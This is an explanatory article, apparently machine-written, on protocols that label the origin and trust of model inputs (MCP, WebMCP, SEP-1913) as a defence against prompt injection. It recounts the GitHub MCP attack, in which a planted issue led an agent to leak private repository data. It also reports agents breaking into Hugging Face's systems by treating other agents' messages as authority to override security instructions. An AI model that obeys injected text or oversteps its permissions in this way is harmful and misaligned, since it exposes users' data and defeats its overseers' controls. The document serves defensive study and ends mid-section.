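# Protocols that label the origin and trust of language model inputs, and what they do for application security

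## How untrusted text reaches a model, and what a label is meant to change

A large language model bases each output on its context, which is everything the application gives it to read. In a plain chatbot, the context holds the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Many newer applications, often called agents, also let the model use tools such as a web search, a mailbox or a code repository, and whatever the tools return goes into the same context. Text by strangers then appears alongside text by the people the application serves, so a stranger can write something meant to steer the model.

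One proposed remedy is to attach a label to an input, meaning machine-readable data that states the input's origin, its trustworthiness or who may read it. Several open specifications include such labels or have drafts that would add them. The main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol by which applications connect language models to outside tools and data, and WebMCP, a related proposal for web browsers. Engineers disagree about what these labels are for, and the disagreement stems from how an application assembles a context.

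### From a list of messages to one sequence

An application's code stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role that labels the text as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the model or a tool. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, describes how a template converts this list before the model runs. The template joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and often inserts control tokens to mark where a message begins or who is speaking. These marks are conventions, and they differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model. Mistral's template brackets only the user's messages, while Zephyr's puts a marker before each speaker's turn. Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves out the marker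 that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Retrieved documents have no fixed place in the list. A developer may paste them into the system message, append them to the user's question or return them as the output of a search tool. Tool results have a fixed place, but it differs between vendors. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model ends its turn with a request that contains an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The application runs the tool and returns the output in a new message whose role is "user", inside a block that marks it as a tool result. OpenAI's harmony format instead uses the tool's name as the role. It ranks the roles for cases of conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool.

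A message's role is therefore a poor record of where its text came from. When a tool fetches a web page, Anthropic's interface puts the text in a user message and OpenAI's format puts it under the tool's name, and neither tag shows who wrote the page.

Roles also indicate authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe them as a privilege scheme in which system instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it. They add that the model receives all of this text, including its own reasoning, as one stream of tokens. The model follows the ranking only to the extent that it has been trained to.

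### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone without authority places in a model's input to make the model treat it as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two gives developers false hope of a complete fix. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection completely because the database engine can never interpret the data as a command, whatever the data contains. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and has no comparable separation between data and commands. David C thinks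 it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as thoroughly as developers can stop SQL injection.

In his example, a recruiter's application asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden request for approval. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the application and only writes text that it will later process. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. Labels on outside content matter mainly for indirect injection, where the user is the victim.

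### The GitHub case of May 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from late 2024, divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. According to its official documentation, the host is the application that runs the model, such as a desktop chat program or a code editor. The host creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, gathers context from all its clients, handles the user's consent and enforces security policies. A server should not be able to see the whole conversation or the other servers.

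According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page, the user or the model starts an action, the host hands it to a client, and the client sends a request to its server. The response returns the same way to the host, which shows it to the user or passes it to the model. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, calls the host the policy enforcement point because the model never connects to a data source itself and the host can hold back a tool request until a user or a policy approves it. The survey also notes that many implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

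Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack along this route. The attack used the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where programmers keep code in repositories. GitHub normally lets anyone file an issue (a bug report or a request) in a public repository. The researchers set up a user with several private repositories and a public one for a small Pacman game. They then filed an issue in the public repository and put an injection in it. The user made a harmless request, asking Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

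The agent fetched the issues and read the hostile one. It then read data from the private repositories into its context and opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Nobody had tampered with the tools, and the user's own account permitted every call. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. The company concluded that the flaw lies in the architecture of the agent system and that GitHub could not fix it by changing its server alone. Its account calls for some caution because it sells guardrails for agent systems and published only one full run, on its own test repositories, without a success rate. The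 run shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would work on a model from late 2026.

### Where the origin drops out

GitHub records who wrote the hostile issue and whether that person has push access, the right to change the repository's code. Once the server puts the issue into a tool result, the author's account name may still appear, but only as part of the returned text. The Model Context Protocol specification allows each piece of content in a result to carry optional notes on its audience, priority and time of modification, but none of these identifies an author.

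The server's identity remains available a little longer, because each client connects to one server and the host's code can record on arrival that the issue came through GitHub's. The host's developer decides whether to keep that information. MCP covers the exchange of context, and according to the Model Context Protocol overview, it does not dictate how an application manages the context it receives. If the host copies the text into its message list and keeps no separate record, the link to the server may be lost. After the template runs, the model receives only the role markers and the text itself.

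The model's output has the same gap. Its request to read a private repository contains an identifier, a tool name and arguments, but no field for the passage that prompted it, so the request looks the same whether the user or the stranger wanted it. To tell the two apart, software has to track which inputs influenced which outputs. Information-flow control, a technique that labels data and checks the labels before each action, is designed to do this.

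In December 2025 GitHub (2025) announced an optional Lockdown mode for its MCP server, which checks the author's identity at the earliest point where it is available. A request to read an issue in a public repository returns an error if the issue's author lacks push access, and the server filters comments by the same test. This would block the hostile issue, but it would also block honest bug reports from strangers, which public issue trackers exist largely to collect. The mode also does not filter text that enters the session through other servers.

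### A risk that belongs to the session

The leak required three capabilities that Willison together calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. GitHub's server provided all three, because it could read private repositories, read issues written by strangers, and open public pull requests.

More often the combination comes about piecemeal. Suppose the user had given the agent permission only to read from GitHub. The hostile issue could still have distorted the agent's answer, but the agent would have had no obvious way to leak the private data. (Willison points out that even a tool that only loads an image, or offers a link for the user to click, can carry data to an attacker.) If the user then connected a second server, one that sends email, the leak would be possible again, even though the GitHub tools had not changed.

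The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reached the same view in March 2026. They wrote that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk is a property of the session and not of any single server. They give the example of a tool that searches email, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. They also cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that executes code on the user's machine.

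Invariant Labs proposed a rule at this level that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have blocked the leak without any label, but it would also block every legitimate task that spans two repositories. If a label reliably told the host that a stranger wrote the issue, the host could leave the session unrestricted until the issue came in and tighten the rules only from then on.

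### Origin, integrity and confidentiality

A label can identify who produced the content. An integrity label specifies how far the content may be trusted to influence actions, and a confidentiality label specifies who may read it. These properties are separate, and small changes to the GitHub example can change one without changing the others.

| Change to the example | Who produced the text | How far it may influence actions | Who may read it |
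|---|---|---|---|
| A different stranger files the same public issue | changes | same | same |
| The repository's owner gives the issue's author push access | same | changes | same |
| The owner makes a private repository public | same | same | changes |

The row on push access is for a host that trusts text by people with push access, as GitHub's Lockdown mode does. Another host might trust only the account's owner, or nobody. Two applications can agree on who wrote an issue and still treat it differently, because integrity is a decision that somebody makes based on the text's origin.

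Integrity and confidentiality also lead to different checks. An integrity check would have stopped the pull request because a stranger's text had entered the session, and a confidentiality check would have stopped it because text from a private repository was about to reach the public. The integrity check could also stop an injected instruction to delete files, which leaks nothing. The confidentiality check is useful even without an attacker. Gaire and colleagues list accidental leaks, such as when a tool with too broad a scope brings sensitive data into the context, alongside deliberate theft. A pending Specification Enhancement Proposal (the formal document for proposing and reviewing changes to MCP) covers both ideas in its title, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations".

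### Who acts on the label

David C relays a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the GitHub case, an agent that had read the stranger's issue would then be able to do only what the stranger could, so it could not read the private repositories. The rule requires an accurate record of origin and a person or program to remove the privileges.

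Even a correct label leaves open the main question of who or what should act on it. If the hostile issue had arrived labeled as written by an account without push access, for information only, and readable by anyone, the host could have written that label into the context and relied on the model to discount the text. The label would then have been a few more tokens in the same sequence as the attack. The host could instead have kept the label outside the model, where ordinary software would compare it with each action the model requests. Or it could have shown the label to the user in a confirmation dialog, as a hint that nobody guarantees. The Model Context Protocol specification sets out principles of consent and access control, but states that MCP cannot enforce them at the protocol level and that implementers should build the safeguards.

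## What the current and proposed specifications label

MCP lets a server attach machine-readable data to a tool's description, a piece of content, or a whole message through a free-form field called `_meta`, but it has no standard field for who wrote a text or how much a host should trust it. SEP-1913, a pending proposal on trust and sensitivity annotations, would add such fields to requests and results. WebMCP has a hint that marks a tool's output as untrusted.

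### Four hints on a tool's description

Before a model can use a server's tools, the client asks the server for a list of them. Each entry gives the tool's name and the form its arguments take. Since the protocol's revision of 26 March 2025, an entry may also contain annotations that describe how the tool behaves. Besides a display title, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol list four, each of them true or false:

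- `readOnlyHint` is true for a tool that does not modify its environment. The default is false. When the value is true, a client may skip the confirmation dialog.
- `destructiveHint` is true for a tool that may delete or overwrite things, and false for one that only adds. The default is true, and a client may show a warning before it runs the tool.
- `idempotentHint` is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is false. When the value is true, a client can safely retry a failed call.
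- `openWorldHint` is true for a tool that may interact with outside entities. The default is true, and a client may check the output for untrusted content and note that the session has crossed a trust boundary.

In the Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the protocol's messages and fields, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing. Another field, `openWorldHint`, indicates whether a tool interacts with external entities. The schema gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as a closed one. What counts as external depends on the installation, since it can mean outside a company's network or outside a single machine. The maintainers advise clients to treat whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

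By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change things, destroy things and reach the outside world. This cautious default works only if the client's code handles missing values correctly. In the official C# library, the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* page defines `DestructiveHint` as true, false or absent. If a programmer treats "absent" as "false", the client will treat every unannotated tool as non-destructive.

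All four annotations are hints, and the schema does not guarantee that they describe the tool faithfully. Under the schema, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

A tool that does several things is hard to annotate accurately, even for an honest server. The developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gives the example of a file manager that can read or delete depending on one argument. Its annotations have to cover the worst case, so the tool is marked as destructive even when the agent is only reading a file. Another draft, SEP-1862, would let the client send the server the actual arguments before the call and receive annotations for that call alone. Until something like it exists, gyorgy recommends a separate tool for each action.

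`openWorldHint` does not distinguish between two risks. A web search and an outgoing email both get the value true because they reach outside entities, but the search brings in text by strangers, while the email can carry private data out. A March 2026 post on Model Context Protocol (2026) annotations describes a possible `egressHint`, which would mark only tools that can send data out, and a possible `reversibleHint`, which would separate moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

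The more basic limit is that these annotations describe a tool, and the server normally sends them before anyone has called it. If GitHub's developers mark the tool that lists issues as read-only and open-world, both values are correct, but they are the same for public and private repositories, and for issues written by the owner or by a stranger. A host that relies on them can only treat all issues as suspect or none. SEP-1862 would change little, because the server would still answer before fetching the text.

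### Annotations on content

A result contains one or more blocks of content, such as text, an image, a sound recording or an embedded file. Each block can have its own annotations, which share a name with the tool annotations but have different fields. `audience` lists who the block is meant for: the user, the assistant (the model) or both. `priority` is a number from 0 (entirely optional) to 1 (effectively required) for how important the data is to operating the server. `lastModified` is a date and time.

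Two of these fields, `audience` and `priority`, are easy to mistake for security labels. `audience` indicates who the content is meant for but, unlike a confidentiality label, does not restrict who receives it. A client may use it to show an image to the user without passing it to the model, or may ignore the field. `priority` measures importance, which has little to do with trust. In the GitHub attack, the server could have accurately marked the hostile issue as meant for the assistant, highly important and modified that morning.

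The annotations also apply to a whole block, so ten issues by ten authors returned in one block of text share one set of annotations. A server may return structured data instead of the text or alongside it, with a separate field for each title or author, but the schema provides no annotations for structured data.

### The free-form field

`_meta` is MCP's general field for extra data and holds any number of named values. Clients and servers can use it on requests and results, and servers can also use it on tool descriptions and individual content blocks. To avoid clashes, a developer can put a domain before the name, as in `com.example/my-field`. MCP reserves some of these prefixes.

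A developer can already put a full security label on a single result, and GitHub and Microsoft do so in the experimental format described in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. However, an off-the-shelf client ignores field names its developers don't know. The maintainers recommend `_meta` when one organisation runs both the client and the server, and for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard field.

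The schema also has no general rule for carrying this data forward from one step to the next. It does specify that clients should preserve `_meta` on tool results when they include those results in later "sampling" requests, in which a server requests text from the host's model. The stated reason is caching, and the protocol's developers have since deprecated sampling.

That deprecation came with the revision of 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no trust or sensitivity label for that revision, but two of the additions come close to one.

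The first is `serverInfo`, which servers should now include in the `_meta` of every result to identify themselves. This is a kind of origin label, but for the hostile issue it would name GitHub's server, which the host can already record, rather than the stranger who wrote the issue. The value is also self-reported and unverified, according to the documentation of the official Python library for the Model Context Protocol. Developers should use it for display, logging and debugging, and never for security.

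The other addition, `cacheScope`, is either "public" or "private" and controls whether shared intermediaries may store a response. This small confidentiality rule applies to lists of tools, prompts and resources, and to resource reads (a resource is a file or other data that a server offers under an address). Tool call results, through which the private data entered the context in the GitHub case, do not have the field.

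### SEP-1913: labels on requests and results

SEP-1913 would fill the gap more directly by attaching labels to the data in a particular request or result, so a server could label two results of the same tool differently. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as the proposal's authors.

According to gyorgy, `sensitiveHint` can be low, medium or high, `privateHint` marks private data, `maliciousActivityHint` marks signs of an attack, and `attribution` records where the data came from. The proposal also extends `openWorldHint` to cover the data as well as the tool. These are draft names and may change.

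The fields cover origin, confidentiality and integrity, the three properties that a label can describe. `attribution` covers origin. `sensitiveHint` and `privateHint` cover confidentiality, but only coarsely, since "high" gives a degree of sensitivity but not who may read the data. The closest fields for integrity are `openWorldHint` and `maliciousActivityHint`. A server can set `openWorldHint` based on whether it fetched the data from outside. It can use `maliciousActivityHint` to flag an attack only if it has some way to detect one, so a value of false may simply mean that an attack went undetected.

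The proposal also has rules for propagation, by which a session takes on labels from the data that enters it. According to the March post, sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, boolean hints combine by union, and attribution accumulates. In symbols, if a session has sensitivity S, a boolean hint B and a set of attributions A, and a new result arrives with s, b and a, the session's new labels are:

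- S′ = max(S, s)
- B′ = B or b
- A′ = A ∪ a

The GitHub attack can serve as an example, with three calls and invented but plausible labels.

1. The agent reads the issues of the public Pacman repository. The server labels the result as low sensitivity, not private and open-world, and attributes it to that repository. The session was empty, so it takes on the same labels.
2. The agent reads a private repository. This result has high sensitivity, is private and not open-world, and has its own attribution. The session's sensitivity rises to high and it becomes private. It also remains open-world, because one true value is enough, and its attributions now include both repositories.
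3. The agent asks to open a pull request in the public repository. The host can compare the session's labels with the tool before it sends the request. One policy that gyorgy mentions is that data marked private must not go to tools marked open-world. Under that policy the host would stop the call.

If the host asks the user instead and the user approves, the server returns a short confirmation with low sensitivity and no private data. Neither of the session's labels can go down, so it stays at high sensitivity and private, and a fourth call to an open-world tool would trigger the same check.

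The session would have ended up with the same labels if the agent had read the private repository before the hostile issue. This is correct, because the leak is possible in either order. Combining by union is cautious only because "true" is the risky value of each of these hints. For `readOnlyHint`, "true" is the safe value, so a union would label a session with one read-only tool and one tool that deletes files as read-only.

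A host must also decide how to treat results without labels. If it counts an unlabelled result as false on every hint and low in sensitivity, a server that sends no labels never changes the state of the session, and the policy in the example would let that server's private data through. If it assumes the worst, a single unlabelled result restricts everything that follows.

The rules also track labels for the whole session, not for each passage. After the second call, a request to thank the stranger for the bug report has the same labels as a request that contains the user's salary. The host could clear the labels by starting a new session, but any private text the agent had saved to a file would be unlabeled when it is read back, unless the server that stores the file supplies the labels again.

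### Who keeps the session's labels

The July 2026 revision does not include these rules, but it affects them by removing sessions from the protocol itself. Every request now has to contain what the server needs to process it, so the session in SEP-1913 can only be the conversation that the host maintains. The host would have to store the labels, combine them after each result and attach them to the next request. A server would learn what other servers had contributed only if the host included that information in the request.

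A company may also run a gateway between its clients and servers to control which tools its employees' agents use. Under the new revision, the headers of a web request include the method name and the tool name, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that gateways can use them to route and authorise requests. A gateway can therefore easily block the tool that opens pull requests. But neither header contains a label, so to block the tool only in sessions that contain private data, the gateway would have to read `_meta` in the message body and understand the names there.

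The April 2026 charter listed SEP-1913 as "Draft", and the group that reviews such proposals had not yet decided whether results should carry annotations at all. Other proposals for single fields, such as `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were open alongside it in March.

### WebMCP

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools, which are functions that an AI agent in the browser can call. For example, an agent on a shop's site can call a product search instead of finding and clicking the right buttons. The site's developer registers each tool in code and can set two hints for the browser or its agent to read. `readOnlyHint` means the same as in MCP. `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose output may include text that the developer does not vouch for, such as customer reviews.

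The second hint, `untrustedContentHint`, describes the content a tool returns, so it covers a case that MCP's `openWorldHint` can miss. `openWorldHint` describes whether a tool contacts outside systems. A developer could reasonably set it to false for a tool that returns reviews from the shop's own database, even though strangers wrote the reviews and one may contain an injection.

Like MCP's annotations, though, it applies to the whole tool and not to a single result. If the product search returns prices and reviews together, the shop's prices get the same mark as the reviews. A developer could avoid this by offering separate tools for prices and reviews. Neither hint identifies an author or specifies who may read the output, so WebMCP has a rough integrity label but no label for origin or confidentiality.

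WebMCP is a draft by a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology. It is not a W3C standard or on the W3C's standards track. Browser makers can implement it, but its fields can still change.

### Individual Internet-Drafts

Some proposals for provenance fields exist only as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises protocols such as HTTP. They include the Context Relay Protocol, which would put provenance in headers, and two drafts abbreviated PLPES and AITLP. Individuals submitted them, and the IETF does not endorse individual drafts, even when they are laid out like finished standards.

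Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, may be replaced by other documents at any time, and should be cited only as work in progress, according to the notice the IETF (2026) prints on them. One draft on securing MCP was due to expire on 14 September 2026. The drafts show that several people want a standard record of origin, but developers cannot yet count on other software to read the fields these drafts define.

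### The specifications side by side

| Specification | What carries the label | Who writes it | Who is expected to read it | Status at the latest date found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool annotations | A tool's entry in the server's list | The server's developer | The client, mainly to decide whether to ask the user | In the protocol since March 2025 |
| MCP content annotations | A block of content | The server | The client, to decide how to use or display the block | In the protocol |
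| MCP `_meta` | Requests, results, tool descriptions and blocks of content | The client or the server | Software whose developers know the field's name | In the protocol; `serverInfo` added in July 2026 |
| SEP-1913 | Requests and results | The server on results, the client on requests | The host, to check later calls | Draft in April 2026; absent from the list of changes of July 2026 |
| WebMCP hints | A tool that a web page registers | The site's developer | The browser or its agent | W3C community group draft, outside the standards track |

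## The view that models can learn to respect labels

One view is that the model itself should act on labels. If a model could reliably identify the source of each part of its input, it could be trained not to follow instructions from sources without authority. Every application built on that model would benefit, and developers would not need to install extra software or write policies.

A model can also take account of what text means, which rules about labels cannot do. SEP-1913's session-wide labels would not distinguish a thank-you note from a leak. A model that respected labels could use the facts in a stranger's bug report, ignore the commands in it and still write the thank-you note. It could also help when the agent takes no action and an injection only distorts a summary. Outside software would have no tool call to block, but a model that treated the bug report as data would summarise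 it correctly.

Developers have tried to get models to respect labels by marking text in the prompt, training the models to rank roles, and changing their architecture.

### From ChatML to a ranking of roles

In 2023 OpenAI published Chat Markup Language (ChatML), a conversation format that marked each message with its role. OpenAI's documentation said this made the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, particularly the boundary between human and AI text. It described this as an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model could identify the source of an instruction.

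Besides markers, a model needs a rule for what to do when two sources disagree. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow the instruction hierarchy, a policy that ranks conflicting instructions by role. The original order was system, user, tool. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user, according to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which cites the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The resulting ranking matches the one in the harmony format, except that harmony also ranks the model's own messages.

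Guo and colleagues define the policy as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest. Then, for each role in turn:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

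The GitHub attack exposes a gap in this rule. A single response could both list the open issues for the user and leak the private repositories, as the hostile issue instructed. The two sets therefore overlap, and the formula, taken literally, allows the stranger's request. To stop the attack, the model must also treat tool results as having no authority of their own, even when no higher-ranked message forbids the instructions in them. Guo and colleagues do call tool messages untrusted inputs. A developer can also close the gap by banning such instructions in the system message, so that the injection conflicts with a higher-ranked message.

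### Marking text in the prompt

Spotlighting combines such a ban with a visible mark on the text it covers. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, developed it at Microsoft for models they could not retrain. The application first transforms the untrusted text. The system message then describes the transformation and tells the model never to obey anything inside the transformed text. They tried three versions:

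- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking runs a special character through the whole text, for example in place of every space, so that the signal continues from beginning to end.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode it to read it.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded in 50 to 60% of cases. A warning in the system message made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, the attack succeeded against datamarking in 8% of cases on GPT-3.5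 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text. GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

These were simple, fixed attacks on models from 2023. The criterion for a successful attack was also strict, since an attack counted as a failure if the model mentioned the keyword but also wrote a proper summary. Hines and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the defence, but they did not test attacks of that kind. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the closing symbol can write it into the document and continue as if the untrusted part were over. Datamarking that places markers only at spaces leaves an attack written without spaces unmarked.

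Their remedy is to place the marks at random positions and generate a new mark for every call. An attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing a mark of k characters drawn from a set of N. The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so an attacker can submit gibberish that becomes a plain command when the application encodes it.

Even a mark that nobody can forge works only if the model heeds it, and the marks may not work as labels at all. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of securing its own models, describes a version of datamarking that inserted marks every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to read them as instructions.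 If that explanation is right, datamarking works more by garbling the attack than by telling the model where the text came from, and its low attack success rates are weak evidence that models understand labels. Hines and colleagues themselves write that they lack a clear understanding of why spotlighting helps.

Google (2026) still recommends spotlighting in its June guidance for developers whose browser agents use WebMCP. It considers delimiting appropriate for low-risk uses because it adds little overhead, though an attacker may guess the closing tag. For high-risk uses it suggests Base64, which makes the text about a third longer but prevents attackers from injecting recognisable tags. The model still decodes the text and reads any command in it, so it must still decide whether to follow the command. Google says agents should apply spotlighting to the output of any tool that carries `untrustedContentHint`,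 and the system message should explain the hint. Its sample instruction tells the model to decode the text for evaluation only, never to follow commands in it blindly, and to prioritise the user's prompts.

The same guidance states that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, because its behaviour is probabilistic. Google therefore treats spotlighting as one layer among several, alongside user confirmation and limits on which sites an agent may contact.

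A2AS, a framework from a group that includes engineers at AWS, Cisco, Google and Meta, would standardise the marks themselves. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a template in which the application wraps the user's commands in `a2as:user` tags and tool responses in `a2as:tool` tags. Other tags, also in the context, hold integrity hashes, defensive instructions and the application's policies. The defensive instructions tell the model to reject malicious input and disregard unsafe content.

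Neelou and colleagues compare A2AS to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The comparison suits the framework's "behavior certificates", which list what an agent may do, because ordinary code checks them when the agent calls a tool. It suits the tags less well, because they depend on the model's own reasoning, whereas a browser checks a site's certificate with fixed code. In their review of earlier defences, Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's compliance makes consistent protection across model versions complicated.

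Marking requires the least from a shared protocol. The host needs to know where each piece of outside text begins and ends and whether to distrust it. It can then choose its own marks and explain them to its model, whichever vendor supplies the model. WebMCP's hint provides this information for a whole tool, while MCP's content blocks provide only the boundaries. With common tags, such as those of A2AS, developers would not have to invent their own, and vendors could train models on them. But attackers would also know the tags, so every host would have to remove or neutralise copies of them in incoming text. A published standard could not include the random marks that Hines and colleagues recommend, but it could specify how to generate them.

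### Training the model to rank roles

A mark explained in the system message works only as well as the model follows that message. Training aims to make the model follow the ranking reliably, so that developers don't have to explain it each time. Neelou and colleagues object that such training is expensive, must be repeated regularly as attacks change, and doesn't help engineers who build on another company's model. The last objection doesn't apply if the vendor has already done the training, since all its customers then benefit.

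Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, treat the ranking as something a model should reason about before it answers. Their training set has 7,192 pairs of system and user messages. In half of them, another model rewrote the user's message so that it contradicts the system message. In one pair, the system message asks for at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user message asks for a meal plan without any special formatting. The training then works as follows:

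1. The model receives both messages and a hint to think about how they relate and to let the system message prevail.
2. It writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A short program checks whether the answer meets the system message's requirement, and the result serves as the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the conflict cases of IHEval, a benchmark for the instruction hierarchy, from 46.5% with the hint alone to 63.5%. In the benchmark's tool-use part, which is closer to indirect prompt injection, accuracy under conflict rose from 33.25% to 38.66%, compared with 84.2% after training when nothing conflicted. The training data contained no tool messages, so the gain of about five points shows that the ranking carries over to a new role to some degree, but the trained model still failed most of the tool conflicts.

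Results on attacks were uneven. On prompt injections from TensorTrust, a collection taken from an online game, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to 32.6%. Against Phi-4-mini-reasoning it rose from 39.5% to 57.9%, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between refusing too much and too little. The attacks were a fixed set, and they say automated attack methods still need testing. The largest model they trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, already scored 91.0% on IHEval's conflicts with the hint alone, and training added only 1.5 points. More capable models may therefore need less of this training to handle ordinary conflicts.

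Guo and colleagues trained a model against an attacker that adapts to it. Each exercise has a high-priority instruction (such as a ban on revealing a PIN), a program that grades the response, and an empty slot for a low-priority message. A second model fills the slot by testing attacks on the current version of the model in training, revising them based on which ones succeed, and submitting its best attempt. The attacks become harder as the model improves. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model does not learn to refuse whenever the word "password" appears.

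They applied this to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score over 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, and its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, rose from 88% to 91%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%.

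The internal set consists of fixed attacks, so a perfect score on it is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who keeps trying. Guo and colleagues therefore also hired 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers beat GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of their tasks and GPT-5-Mini-R on 11.7%. When a second copy of the model checked each response for violations, the figure fell to 7.1%. In another test, they trained a version of GPT-5 without safeguards to attack GPT-5-Mini-R. Its success rate started low and rose during training.

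This is good evidence that training makes attacks succeed less often and take more work. But the human attackers worked on the same types of task as in the training set, such as extracting a PIN or getting the model to say a banned word. They did not attack an agent that reads web pages. A defense that determined attackers beat one time in ten is also far from guaranteeing the security of a mailbox that processes thousands of messages from strangers.

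The choice of training examples matters. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found no conflicts between two goals in OpenAI's or NVIDIA's training sets. Yet many injections create this kind of conflict. The hostile GitHub issue, for example, gave the agent a competing task.

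To fill the gap, they built 9,544 exercises in which the system message and the user's message each contain an instruction to process the other. In one, the system message is an instruction to enclose the user's message in tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's instruction without carrying it out, so the model practises treating a command as text to work on.

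Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without it. Across four benchmarks, some with instructions injected into tool results, training on these exercises raised the average share by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. In one test, a repository's README file contained an instruction to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run the command, while the trained model summarised the repository and asked first. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to their models, and they say it is unknown whether the gains would persist against them.

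Their paper opens with the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override security instructions in the system message. The usual hierarchy of system, developer, user and tool roles has no separate level for other agents.

For training to work across vendors, a shared protocol would have to define a small set of levels, their order, and which origins belong to each. Today the tool role covers both the user's own calendar and a stranger's bug report, and not every vendor uses it. A host could translate MCP labels into each vendor's roles, but the translation would lose any distinction the vendor's model had not learned. A new label such as "written by an account without push access" would therefore have little effect on a trained ranking until vendors trained on it. The levels would also have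 to stay stable, because changing them would mean retraining.

### Building origin into the model

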